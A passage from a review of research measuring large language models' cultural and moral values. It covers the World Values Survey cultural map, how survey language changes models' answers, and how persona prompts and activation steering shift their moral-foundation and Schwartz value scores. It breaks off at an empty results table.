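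Larger comparisons using other instruments suggest that models differ in fairly orderly ways. According to *GYROval*, centred scores for 44 models on a test called ValuePortrait had reliabilities ranging from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. A model that endorses one expression of a value therefore tends to endorse other expressions of it. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) built a set of values from models' own text instead of using Schwartz's. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality rose together and fell as risk-taking rose, and the values formed their own circular structure. The main opposition resembles Schwartz's opposition between conservation and openness to change, so models may differ largely in how cautious their developers have made them.

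## World Values Survey answers and where models fall on the cultural map

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map turns answers to ten World Values Survey (WVS) questions into two coordinates, which can be used to place a respondent among countries. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used the map to compare OpenAI's models with people in 107 countries and territories. The 2024 version covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Their default answers were closest to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Several later studies have reused the method.

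### From ten answers to a position

Tao and colleagues built the human map from 393,536 individual responses to the last three waves of the WVS and the European Values Study, which includes the same questions. They then asked each model the ten questions, each preceded by the sentence "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The model had to reply with only a score or an option.

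The researchers set the temperature to 0, so repeating a prompt would have added little information. Instead, they varied the opening sentence, using ten descriptions that included "a typical person", "an individual" and "a world citizen". They tested GPT-3 with only the first description because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others.

The models' answers play no part in building the map. If $x_i$ is a model's coded answer to question $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human answers, the model's coordinates are

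$$X = 1.81\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} + 0.38, \qquad Y = 1.61\sum_{i=1}^{10} v_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} - 0.01$$

The weights $w_i$ and $v_i$ come from the principal component analysis of the human data. The other constants come from the WVS Association and put the result on the scale of its published map. Higher $X$ means stronger self-expression values, and higher $Y$ means stronger secular-rational values. Tao and colleagues averaged each model's coordinates over the ten wordings and measured the straight-line distance from that average to each country's position.

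| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | – | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
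| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

All five models were well toward the self-expression end. They varied more on the traditional-secular axis, with no trend from older to newer models. Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean toward self-expression could come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of a US development team. Their experiment can't separate these causes.

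The last two columns show the results when the prompt described an average human being "born in" and "living in" a particular country. The prompt brought GPT-4o much closer to Jordan, reducing its distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but moved it further from Finland (0.20 to 2.43), Switzerland (0.45 to 2.48) and Taiwan (2.40 to 3.94). GPT-4o may have overshot by choosing the most stereotypically Finnish answer to each question, though the published distances don't show which direction it moved. Even with the country named, its average error was about as large as the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

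### Earlier comparisons

*Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and four colleagues, had already compared GPT's answers with WVS data. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reports that the earlier paper found models' answers to psychological measures to be outliers among the world's populations and most similar to those of WEIRD populations. These findings are compatible because a model's answers can be closest to those of Western countries and still be unlike any of them.

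Durmus and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, a benchmark that compares models' opinions with those of people around the world. Daryani and colleagues list their study among the early ones in which models' answers resembled those of people in the United States and in other English-speaking or Protestant European populations. Nguyen and Ahmad add that gaps remained when the prompt told the models to represent a specific country.

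The World Values Benchmark also dates from this period, although its full description is recent. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) reports tests of PaLM that she ran in 2022 as a Google intern. She had the model's probabilities for every answer, so she could compare whole distributions with those of national samples. She averaged the answers over 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question, then corrected for PaLM's general preference for phrases such as "very important". Each step moved the smaller, 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM across the map.

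| Method | Secular-rational | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Several wordings | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Several wordings, with correction | 0.78 | 0.64 |

These units differ from Tao's. Johnson places the final position near Spain and Luxembourg, and the much larger 540-billion-parameter version ended up in almost the same place. The two versions' final secular scores match to four decimal places, which suggests that the correction may have removed real differences between them. The thesis describes the correction in two ways. In one passage, Johnson divides out the model's preference for certain phrases. In another, she also replaces that preference with the human distribution from the survey, which would pull any model toward human answers.

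PaLM's combined answers placed it near Spain on the cultural map, but few of its individual answers resembled Spanish ones. They were closest to American answers on belief in hell, abortion, and freedom versus security, and to Russian and Vietnamese answers on whether the respondent would object to gay neighbors.

### Newer models, including Chinese ones

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the map study with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the most recent), three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, another Chinese model, Yi-6B, and AceGPT, which was trained for Arabic. Ten of the 12 answered enough questions to be placed on the map, all in the self-expression half. Qwen2.5-7B (3.38) and Yi-6B (3.28) scored nearly as high on self-expression as GPT-4o (3.66), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much closer to the middle (1.28). Secular-rational scores ranged from −1.72 to 3.96.

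GPT-4o's position was close to the one from Tao's study, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the two maps have different units. Nguyen and Ahmad built their map from the averages of 88 countries rather than from individuals' answers, but applied the same scaling constants.

The two models without a position on the map are missing because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion with any of 30 prompts, and AceGPT refused the question about national pride. Without a position for AceGPT, the map does not show whether training on Arabic text moves a model toward Arab countries.

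Other comparisons also suggest that models from Chinese developers don't necessarily answer like Chinese respondents. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that when DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 were prompted in English, their answers were closer to those from the United States than to those from China. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model answer as personas from three countries, and compared their answers with those of WVS respondents. The worst match was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese respondents. But Qwen3-4B was by far the smallest of the three models, so it may have been worse at the task.

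*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It prompted models in their developers' languages and scored them on Hofstede's dimensions, another system for comparing national cultures. Qwen's answers closely matched Chinese values on every dimension. DeepSeek's did not, and they showed as little acceptance of hierarchy as the American models' answers. Taken together, though, the two Chinese models came close to Chinese values.

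*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared seven models directly with WVS respondents from 64 countries. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele's summary, the models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst.

In 2026, Daryani and colleagues tested the newest models in this research, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model to estimate how "a population of adults" would answer the map's questions. Depending on the model, the estimated position was an average of 0.49 to 0.62 units from the 40 countries in the study. Those countries are an average of 0.40 units from the map's center, so an estimate at the exact center would have been closer to them on average than any model's estimate.

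Those distances show that the models' estimates for an unspecified population are off-center, but not in which direction. When the prompt named a country, three of the four models placed it 0.04 to 0.12 units too far toward self-expression, while Gemini showed no such bias. These errors are in the models' forecasts, not their own answers, and are small compared with the distances between countries.

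### What a position can hide

All ten wordings in Tao's study describe a person rather than address the model as a model, and the description can affect the answers. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) kept the phrase "average human being", although they deny that such a person exists, and added 234 occupations to it. Averaged over five open models, most occupational fields stayed on the self-expression side, near Protestant Europe. Accounting and insurance moved toward the secular end and the Confucian countries, and religious occupations moved toward the traditional end.

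The word "average" probably does not cause the Western result. Three of Tao's wordings mention only "a human being", "a person" or "an individual", and Tao's team found no systematic effect of wording. Answers based on a literal reading of "average human being" should also have landed near the middle of the map. If GPT-4o's answers were predictions of the average person's, they were far too Western.

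The small number of questions is a more serious problem for exact positions. The loadings that Johnson reproduces from the WVS Association imply that the question about trust has a weight of roughly 0.25 to 0.3 on the self-expression axis. A switch from distrust to trust, worth 2.3 standard deviations in the earlier example, therefore moves a model on the map by about

$$1.81 \times 0.27 \times 2.3 \approx 1.1$$

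units, more than five times the distance between GPT-4o and Finland. Averaging over several wordings reduces this jump only if the model's answer changes from one wording to another.

Tone can have a similar effect. When Nguyen and Ahmad made the instructions friendly or combative instead of neutral, Mistral 7B moved by as much as 2.41 units on their map, but Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both tones pushed the models further toward self-expression and secular values.

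Two coordinates also leave out most of the information in the ten answers. In Tao's data, the two components explain 39% of the variation between individuals, compared with the 20% they would explain if the ten questions were uncorrelated. A respondent's position on the map therefore doesn't predict their answers well, and a model can be next to Finland and still disagree with most Finns on several questions.

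Some of the questions also make little sense for a model because they are about the respondent's own life. These include two of the five indicators on the self-expression axis, happiness and signing petitions. If a model answers that it has signed a petition, its score rises even though it never signed one. On the other axis, pride in one's nationality and the importance of God in one's life have the same problem. Researchers could check how much this matters by leaving these questions out and recalculating the positions of both models and countries.

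Another solution is to replace the questions with scenarios. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) writes scenarios for the map's indicators and converts the model's probability of an answer to the original WVS scale, so 50% becomes 5.5 on a ten-point scale. That score may not indicate a moderate opinion, as a 5 or 6 from a person does, because the model may be split between two opposite opinions.

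*GYROval* gave 20 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, 224 scenarios with two acceptable courses of action. The models' ranking on each axis was fairly stable across topics, roles, temperatures and two languages, even though their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. No people took the test, so it can show that one model is more secular than another but not which country either resembles. The position of the options may also have influenced the ranking. The second option raised the score in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify which option did so, and the main test never swapped the options.

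The map plots a model's answers alongside national averages. Suppose that 55% of a country's people trust others and 55% have signed a petition. A model that gives the majority answer to both questions will score higher on self-expression than the country does, because the national average includes the other 45%. The model may then land next to a more self-expressive country, even though it gave the first country's majority answers. On the question about homosexuality, GPT-4o and three other models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study always chose 10, the most accepting answer, which a country could average only if every respondent chose it.

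The comparison can also make a model look too typical. Individuals are widely scattered on Tao's map, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 units on the self-expression axis and 1.6 on the other. Finns vary somewhat less than people worldwide, but very few of them can be as close to the Finnish average as GPT-4o, which is 0.20 units away. Daryani and colleagues avoid the mismatch by asking for a distribution of answers, whose average can be compared with a country's average.

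### How much of the Western result remains

These problems rule out most claims that a model resembles one particular country. A single answer can move a model by a whole unit, so a difference of half a unit between Finland and Australia is too small to interpret. The two map studies also don't support a general conclusion about where models fall on the secular-rational axis, since models are spread widely along it in both.

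The lean toward self-expression is better supported. GPT-4o was 4.10 units from Jordan, about four times the distance it would move if it switched its answer on trust. All five models in Tao's study and all ten that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the same side of the map, and their developers were in the United States, France and China. Comparisons that don't use the map also find that models' answers fit the United States and other Western populations better than Egypt or Bangladesh. These comparisons use many of the same survey questions and some of the same models, but not the map's weights or scaling.

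Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in each model's answers, from random sampling and changes of wording, with the differences between models. The noise was larger for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, which is a good reason not to rank models by their positions on the map. This is their strongest criticism of map studies, but it does little to weaken the finding that models give Western answers. If all the models gave similar Western answers, the differences between them would be small, and even a little noise would exceed them.

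The cause of the lean is less clear. Tao and colleagues suggest that it comes from the training text. If so, Chinese models should fall closer to China on the map, but Qwen2.5 and Yi-6B did not. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the result partly to the test itself, which consisted of ten questions in English in both their study and Tao's.

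## What changes when the survey is given in another language

Most of the answers described so far were to questions in English, and Nguyen and Ahmad consider this one reason why models look Western. A language model learns to continue a text the way similar texts continue in its training documents. If a question about religion is in Arabic, Arabic speakers wrote most of the relevant documents, so the answer should be closer to what Arabic speakers believe.

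Models might also give similar answers in every language, because they may process much of what they read in a form that all languages share, and because developers do most of their post-training in English. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, describe the two possibilities as a polyglot, who holds the same views in every language, and a multitude of monolingual speakers who disagree. Even if a model's answers do vary by language, they might not match those of national populations, because people who write online are not a random sample of those populations and some governments censor what they write.

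Researchers testing this idea need to know whether answers change with the language, whether they move toward those of its speakers, and whether the change is larger than the effect of trivial changes to the prompt. Suppose that Egyptians rate the importance of God at 9 out of 10 on average, and that a model answers 4 in English. If it answers 2 in Arabic, the language matters, but the answer has moved away from the Egyptian average. If it answers 6, the answer has moved toward that average, but this would mean little if a slightly reworded English question also produced a 6.

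### How much the answers change

Studies of all kinds find some difference in models' answers between languages. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models' values were fairly consistent within one language but could differ between English and Chinese. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) combined several wordings of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire prompt in each language and still found different profiles, though it treats the profiles as a rough diagnostic and not as evidence of the models' actual moral orientation.

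In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in eight languages, including Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Spanish, with 100 repetitions. The models' moral profiles varied with the language, and some models stayed closer than others to Western or English-speaking norms. The repetitions don't show whether another, equally good translation would have given the same average.

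Schwartz's questionnaires have had less attention. *GYROval* lists a 2026 study by Zhang and Han that gave an older 57-item Schwartz survey to 30 models, but only six of them answered in both English and Chinese.

Labat and colleagues made the most careful comparison between the effect of language and the noise caused by prompt format. They used 24 questions with five-point scales from the European Values Study in eight European languages, all in versions that human translators had produced for the original survey. For each question, they wrote 5,760 prompts by combining the eight languages with all 120 orders of the answer options, two kinds of option label and three ways of ending the prompt. They treated the most probable option label as the model's answer. Of more than 30 open models, only seven were consistent enough on a first set of ten questions to be worth testing on the rest.

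The team then grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, and measured how unpredictable they were. This uncertainty, $H(R)$, is zero bits if a model always gives the same answer and 1.58 bits if it gives all three equally often. The part that disappears once the language $L$ is known is the mutual information:

$$I(R;L) = H(R) - H(R \mid L)$$

The table shows averages over the 24 questions, in bits.

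| Model | Total uncertainty | Removed by knowing the language | Removed by knowing the option order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.05 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Mistral NeMo | 1.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Language accounts for between a sixth and a third of the uncertainty about the answer. Labat and colleagues conclude that language predicts the answer better than option order does, but their normalized score favors variables with few possible values, and there are eight languages and 120 orders. Some correction is reasonable because a variable with many values removes a little uncertainty by chance, but a standard estimate puts that effect at only about 0.03 bits here. Language matters about as much as option order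 for most of these models, and more for a few.

The team tested every language with every order, so order can't explain the differences between languages. The labels and prompt endings had little effect. The team did not test paraphrases, so changing the language may have no more effect than rewording the same item in English.

Language made the most difference to questions about work and family, such as whether people need a job to develop their talents and whether children have a duty to care for sick parents. When asked about putting work before leisure, Llama 3.1 70B's most common answer was to agree in two languages, to stay neutral in three and to disagree in three. By contrast, all seven models mostly disagreed in all eight languages that employers should favor men over women, and they were almost as unanimous that homosexual couples make equally good parents.

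Labat and colleagues suspect that post-training against harmful output makes a model's answers about discrimination the same in every language but doesn't affect its answers about work and family. If so, the same model will appear more consistent across languages on a survey made up mostly of questions about tolerance than on one about family duties.

### Whether answers move toward the language's speakers

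Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, tested three pre-chatbot language models that fill in missing words. They turned survey items into statements with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is", to be completed with "important" or "unimportant", and translated them into 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country. The models' answers differed between languages, but these differences did not match those between the countries' survey results. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, repeated the test on a later model with 237 WVS statements and found only weak correlations with the human data. Further training on multilingual text improved the correlations slightly.

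*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2025) reviews earlier work on chatbots and describes conflicting results. Cao and colleagues found in 2023 that an early ChatGPT generally matched a culture better when prompted in that culture's language. Durmus and colleagues found no consistent improvement in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. Kharchenko and colleagues translated questions on five of Hofstede's cultural dimensions into 35 languages and tested five models. The only significant correlations with human scores were for GPT-4o on individualism, in languages with plenty of online text. Since the study covered 25 combinations of model and dimension, success in one of them could easily be due to chance.

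Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether a model's values come from its original training text or from post-training, which is mostly in English. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country or a small region. Danish prompts should therefore produce Danish values if the original text is the source, and American values if post-training is. The team asked three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and named no country. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified the invented replies as for or against, and the team correlated the share in favor of each topic with the share in real survey data.

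In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to Americans than to the Dutch. In Danish, three of the six were closer to Americans than to Danes, and the bias was smaller in later OpenAI models. In Portuguese, none of the models favored American values over those of Brazil and Portugal. Neither explanation fits these results neatly. The results also come from comparing the same set of answers with two populations, so they show whether a model's Danish answers are closer to those of Danes or Americans, but not whether asking in Danish brought them closer to Danes.

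The Dutch result is surprising because GPT-4 Turbo's English answers in Tao and colleagues' study were closest to those from the Netherlands. However, the difference may have nothing to do with language, since the two studies used different questions and only Rystrøm and colleagues asked for forecasts.

In all four languages, Gemma models that did better on tests in the language also matched its speakers' values better. Among OpenAI's models this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models matched worse. The strongest predictor of a good match was consistency, meaning how well a model's answers correlated with the answers it gave on the same topics another time.

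Part of that last result follows from arithmetic. If a model's answers correlate at only 0.25 with its own repeated answers, their expected correlation with any population's answers is at most $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$, however accurately the model represents the culture. The best match Rystrøm and colleagues found was about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in their data correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95. Models answered less consistently in the other three languages than in English, so a poor match in Danish may come from noise rather than American values.

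Models that take the MFQ-30 in Norwegian differ similarly from local people. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared six open models with 1,282 Norwegians on a scale from 6 to 36. Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, about six points above the Norwegian averages, but was close to the averages on the three binding foundations. Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 on purity, against 20.0 for Norwegians. Answering in Norwegian was evidently not enough to give either model a Norwegian profile. The study had no English condition, so it could not show whether answering in Norwegian helped.

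### Languages with little text online

If models learn a people's values from text in its language, they should reproduce those values worst where there is little text. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, tested this with 94 WVS questions in 21 languages, pairing each language with one country. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each question in the local language, averaged three answers, and counted an error if the result differed from the human average by at least half of that average. They measured available text by each language's share of the world's websites, which ranges from about half for English to 0.0001% for Hausa and Shona.

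The logarithm of a language's share of text explained 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rates and 72% in GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o had improved mainly in languages with little text and had become somewhat worse for the United States.

This correlation is strong, but it is little evidence about the effect of the prompt's language, because the prompt also included an instruction to answer as a citizen of the country. Asking GPT-4o the same questions about Ethiopians in English would have separated the two effects. If the errors were just as frequent in English, the cause would be that the model knows little about Ethiopians, or that their answers are far from its default ones. Two exceptions point to a cause of this kind. Errors were relatively rare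 in Swahili and Hindi, which have few websites, and Kazemi and colleagues suggest that this is because so many people in Kenya and India use English.

The definition of an error is also stricter for countries with low averages. If a country's average on a ten-point question is 8, the model can answer anything from 5 to 10 without an error, but if the average is 2, an answer of 3 counts as an error. On the WVS's ethical questions, 1 means that something is never justifiable, so the test is strictest for the populations that most condemn abortion or homosexuality. Many of the languages with little online text are spoken by such populations. Ethical values were among the three topics where these languages had clearly higher error rates, along with security and political culture.

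Kazemi and colleagues left out Mandarin. The Chinese survey lacked many of the questions, and the error rate on the rest was extremely high for a language used on 1.2% of all websites. Including Mandarin would probably have weakened the correlation between a language's share of websites and its error rate.

### What else changes with the language

Even official translations often change a question's meaning slightly. The English WVS asks whether children suffer when a mother works for pay. A native speaker who checked the survey for Kazemi and colleagues said the Vietnamese version asks about a mother who spends too much time working. In Hausa, a question about crime uses a word for terrorism. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that "having casual sex" became sex with frequently changing partners in German and sex outside marriage in Arabic.

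Such differences can make a model appear to adapt to a culture when it has not. More people will agree with the Vietnamese wording, that children suffer if the mother works too much, than with the English wording, and so will a model with the same opinion in both languages. Its Vietnamese answer will then move toward those of Vietnamese respondents, who answered the same altered question. A new, literal translation avoids this, but the model then gets a different question from the one people answered. One possible check is to translate the Vietnamese version back into English and give the model that version too. If its answers shift by as much as they did in Vietnamese, the wording is responsible.

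Scale labels cause a similar problem. A translation of "very important" may be stronger or weaker than the English label, or a more common phrase, which matters if a model favors certain phrases, as PaLM did. People also use scales differently. Japanese respondents tend to avoid the top of the MFQ-2 scale, so a model that gave lower ratings in Japanese would match them better without sharing any more of their priorities.

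A model may also understand the survey less well in some languages. Three of the six models in the Norwegian study failed its attention check, including both that specialize in Norwegian. One of these, NorMistral 7B, answered 1 to almost everything until Andersen and Dichas ended the prompt with the Norwegian word for "answer". The models that failed gave flat or middling ratings that could look close to the human averages. This is a particular problem for moral foundations, because equal scores on all five foundations resemble those of conservatives. A model that barely understands a language could therefore seem to have adopted its speakers' traditional values.

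Missing answers can also distort the comparison. Rystrøm and colleagues collected 300 responses for each model and language, but between 111 and 299 remained after they removed those in the wrong format or language. They dropped Llama because it tended to reply in English whatever the language of the prompt. Zhong and colleagues scored unanswered questions about feelings and health as a neutral 3 out of 5, which makes refusals look like moderate answers. Under that rule, a model that refuses 10% of the time in English and 40% in Arabic, and otherwise always answers 5, would score 4.8 in English and 4.2 in Arabic. The difference would come entirely from the refusals.

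For most large languages, there is also no single population to compare a model's answers with. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) includes a condition where language is the only cue, and it uses Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco and Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. One set of answers can't match all three populations that share a language, and the language of the question doesn't indicate which one the model should match. Pairing each language with one country, as Rigouts Terryn and Bulté did, makes the comparison possible but somewhat arbitrary.

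Answers that change with the language don't prove that a respondent lacks values of its own. The psychologists Sylvia Chen and Michael Bond reported in 2010 that bilinguals in Hong Kong expressed somewhat different personalities in Chinese and English, in line with what they thought typical of each language's speakers. The human averages in these studies come mostly from people answering in a language they use every day. Bilinguals who take the survey in both languages would be a better comparison for a multilingual model, because they would show how much one respondent's answers normally change between languages.

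### The effect of language alone

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared prompting a model in a country's language with naming the country in the prompt. They put 39 WVS questions and 24 of Hofstede's to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, in 11 languages. They used official translations where these existed, and native speakers checked the prompts. Some prompts were in the local language and named no nationality. Others asked for the perspective of, say, an Egyptian person, either in Arabic or in English. The team ran every prompt 12 times and collected 332,640 responses.

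Both the language and the named nationality changed the answers, but naming the nationality brought them closer to those of people in that country. Naming it in the local language worked no better than naming it in English. Consistent with this, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models often gave English-centric answers even when writing in other languages, and that explicit cultural context brought out local knowledge they already had. A prompt in Arabic without cultural context therefore seems to leave much of what a model knows about Arabic speakers unused.

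Whatever the prompt, the models in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study gave answers closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Their answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. The neutral answers may partly explain the closeness to Japan, where respondents tend to choose the middle of rating scales. Still, ten models from three continents kept much the same profile in 11 languages, so English questions can't be the main reason models' answers look Western. Changing the language changes some answers, especially about work and family, but it doesn't reliably make a model answer like speakers of that language.

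## Answering as a partisan or as a person with given values

A persona prompt tells a model who to be before it answers, as in "You are a politically and ethically Conservative." The description becomes part of the text that the model continues, which makes answers that would suit such a person more probable without changing the model itself.

If the simulation works, the score moves in the intended direction, the whole profile matches that of real people of that kind, and the role lasts throughout the conversation. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose a model scores 2.0 on authority by default and real conservatives average 3.3. If a conservative persona raises the score to 4.6, the direction is right, but the model is as far from the conservative average as before. If the score then falls to 2.5 after 20 messages about chess, the role hasn't lasted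 either.

### Moving the scores

Almost any character description moves MFQ scores. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 100 descriptions and asked each of the 30 items ten times per persona. If $\mu_{pq}$ is the average answer to item $q$ under persona $p$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ is the standard deviation of the ten answers, their two measures are

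$$S = \text{mean}_q\big(\text{SD}_p(\mu_{pq})\big), \qquad R = \frac{1}{\text{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})}$$

Susceptibility, $S$, is how much a model's answers differ between personas, and it ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 points on the 0 to 5 scale. Robustness, $R$, is how steady the answers are within one persona. It ranged from about 3.3 for the Grok models and DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation across repeated answers of 0.3 points in the least steady models and 0.01 in the steadiest. The low temperature of 0.1 widens this gap. The two measures were unrelated (a correlation of −0.03), so a model can answer steadily in each role and still change a lot between roles.

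Costa and colleagues found sharp differences between companies in robustness but not in susceptibility. They conclude that post-training determines robustness and that the original training determines susceptibility. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. Model family accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, but with only 15 models in six families, a share that large could have arisen by chance.

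Political personas usually shift the scores in the expected direction. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal personas gave more to care and fairness. This held for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Politics and personality had stronger and more consistent effects than the personas' other traits.

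In the Norwegian study, Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona who cares about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly, and another who cares about loyalty, institutions and tradition. Switching between them changed Gemma 4's scores by an average of 16 points per cluster of foundations on a scale from 6 to 36, more than three times the standard deviation among Norwegians. Scores hardly changed for two of the models that had failed the attention check.

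Describing a persona in terms of loyalty and tradition almost determines its answers to items about loyalty and tradition, so its answers about values the prompt leaves out are more informative. Hyland, Newsham and Prince at Lancaster University examined these other values in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, using GPT-4o mini and the PVQ-RR. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they wrote one persona with three words that express the value and another with three words that negate it. The words for self-direction, for example, came from a list that includes freedom, creativity and independence. The model answered the questionnaire 300 times as each persona.

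Every persona that affirmed a value scored higher on it than a "neutral individual" did, and every persona that rejected a value scored lower on it. Scores on the other values shifted much as Schwartz's circle predicts. Personas that rejected stimulation or self-direction answered like personas that embraced conformity, tradition or security, and those that rejected benevolence or universalism answered like the persona devoted to power. The earlier experiments with value anchors had shown that models can fill in the rest of a profile from one endorsed value, and these results show that they can also do so from one rejected value.

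Security was the exception. The persona that rejected it still scored above the human median on personal security, while the one that embraced it scored below the median on security for society. Hyland and colleagues suggest that the prompts only partly worked or that people care more about security than the model does. They also admit that some of their trait words fitted the values poorly.

Their preliminary tests, which used a prompt with no assigned values, show that some of the consistency comes from putting all the items in one prompt. When the team sent each item separately, none of the 19 value scales reached an acceptable reliability. With all 57 items in one prompt, 16 did, or 13 when the items were shuffled. In separate calls, random variation in one answer can't affect the next, so nothing makes the items for one value rise and fall together across runs. In a single prompt, the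 model can match each rating to the ones it has just written, so good reliability may mean only that it matched its earlier answers.

### Moving one foundation at a time

Andersen and Dichas also tried to raise loyalty alone by adding a vector to a model's activations, as Yu and colleagues did for care. They made the vector from one sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal, so subtracting it should have pushed the model toward betrayal. The table shows the results for Gemma 4.

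| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

Loyalty rose by 5.7 points, but purity rose by 5.9 and authority by more than 8. Some increase in purity and authority would be normal, because people who value loyalty tend to value them too. Based on the correlations in the Norwegian sample, someone who scores 5.7 points above average on loyalty should score about 3.7 points above average on authority, 4.0 on purity and 1.9 on care. The model's authority score rose by more than twice the expected amount, and its care score fell by nearly eight points when it should have risen slightly.

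The intervention seems mainly to have blurred the differences between items. Steering in either direction pulled the five scores closer together, and steering toward betrayal raised the loyalty score by a point. In two Qwen3 models, all five scores ended up within 0.13 points of one another. Steering toward betrayal also brought Gemma 4 closer to the Norwegian profile than it was without steering, because the flatter scores happened to be nearer the human averages. The team used a single pair of sentences and one layer of the network, so a better vector might still isolate loyalty.

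### From moral personas to political answers

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tested whether giving a model a moral persona also changes its politics. They gave each of 12 models a set of answers that endorsed or rejected one moral value, told it that these answers described its own moral orientation, and then asked it to respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. The test scores responses from −10 to 10 on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In other versions of the experiment, the model predicted how a person with that orientation would answer, or acted as a strategist choosing the answers that would attract such a voter.

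The table shows the average difference between endorsing and rejecting each value. The first number in each cell is the shift to the economic right, and the second is the shift toward authoritarianism.

| Value | Answering as itself | Predicting a person | Attracting a voter |
|---|---|---|---|
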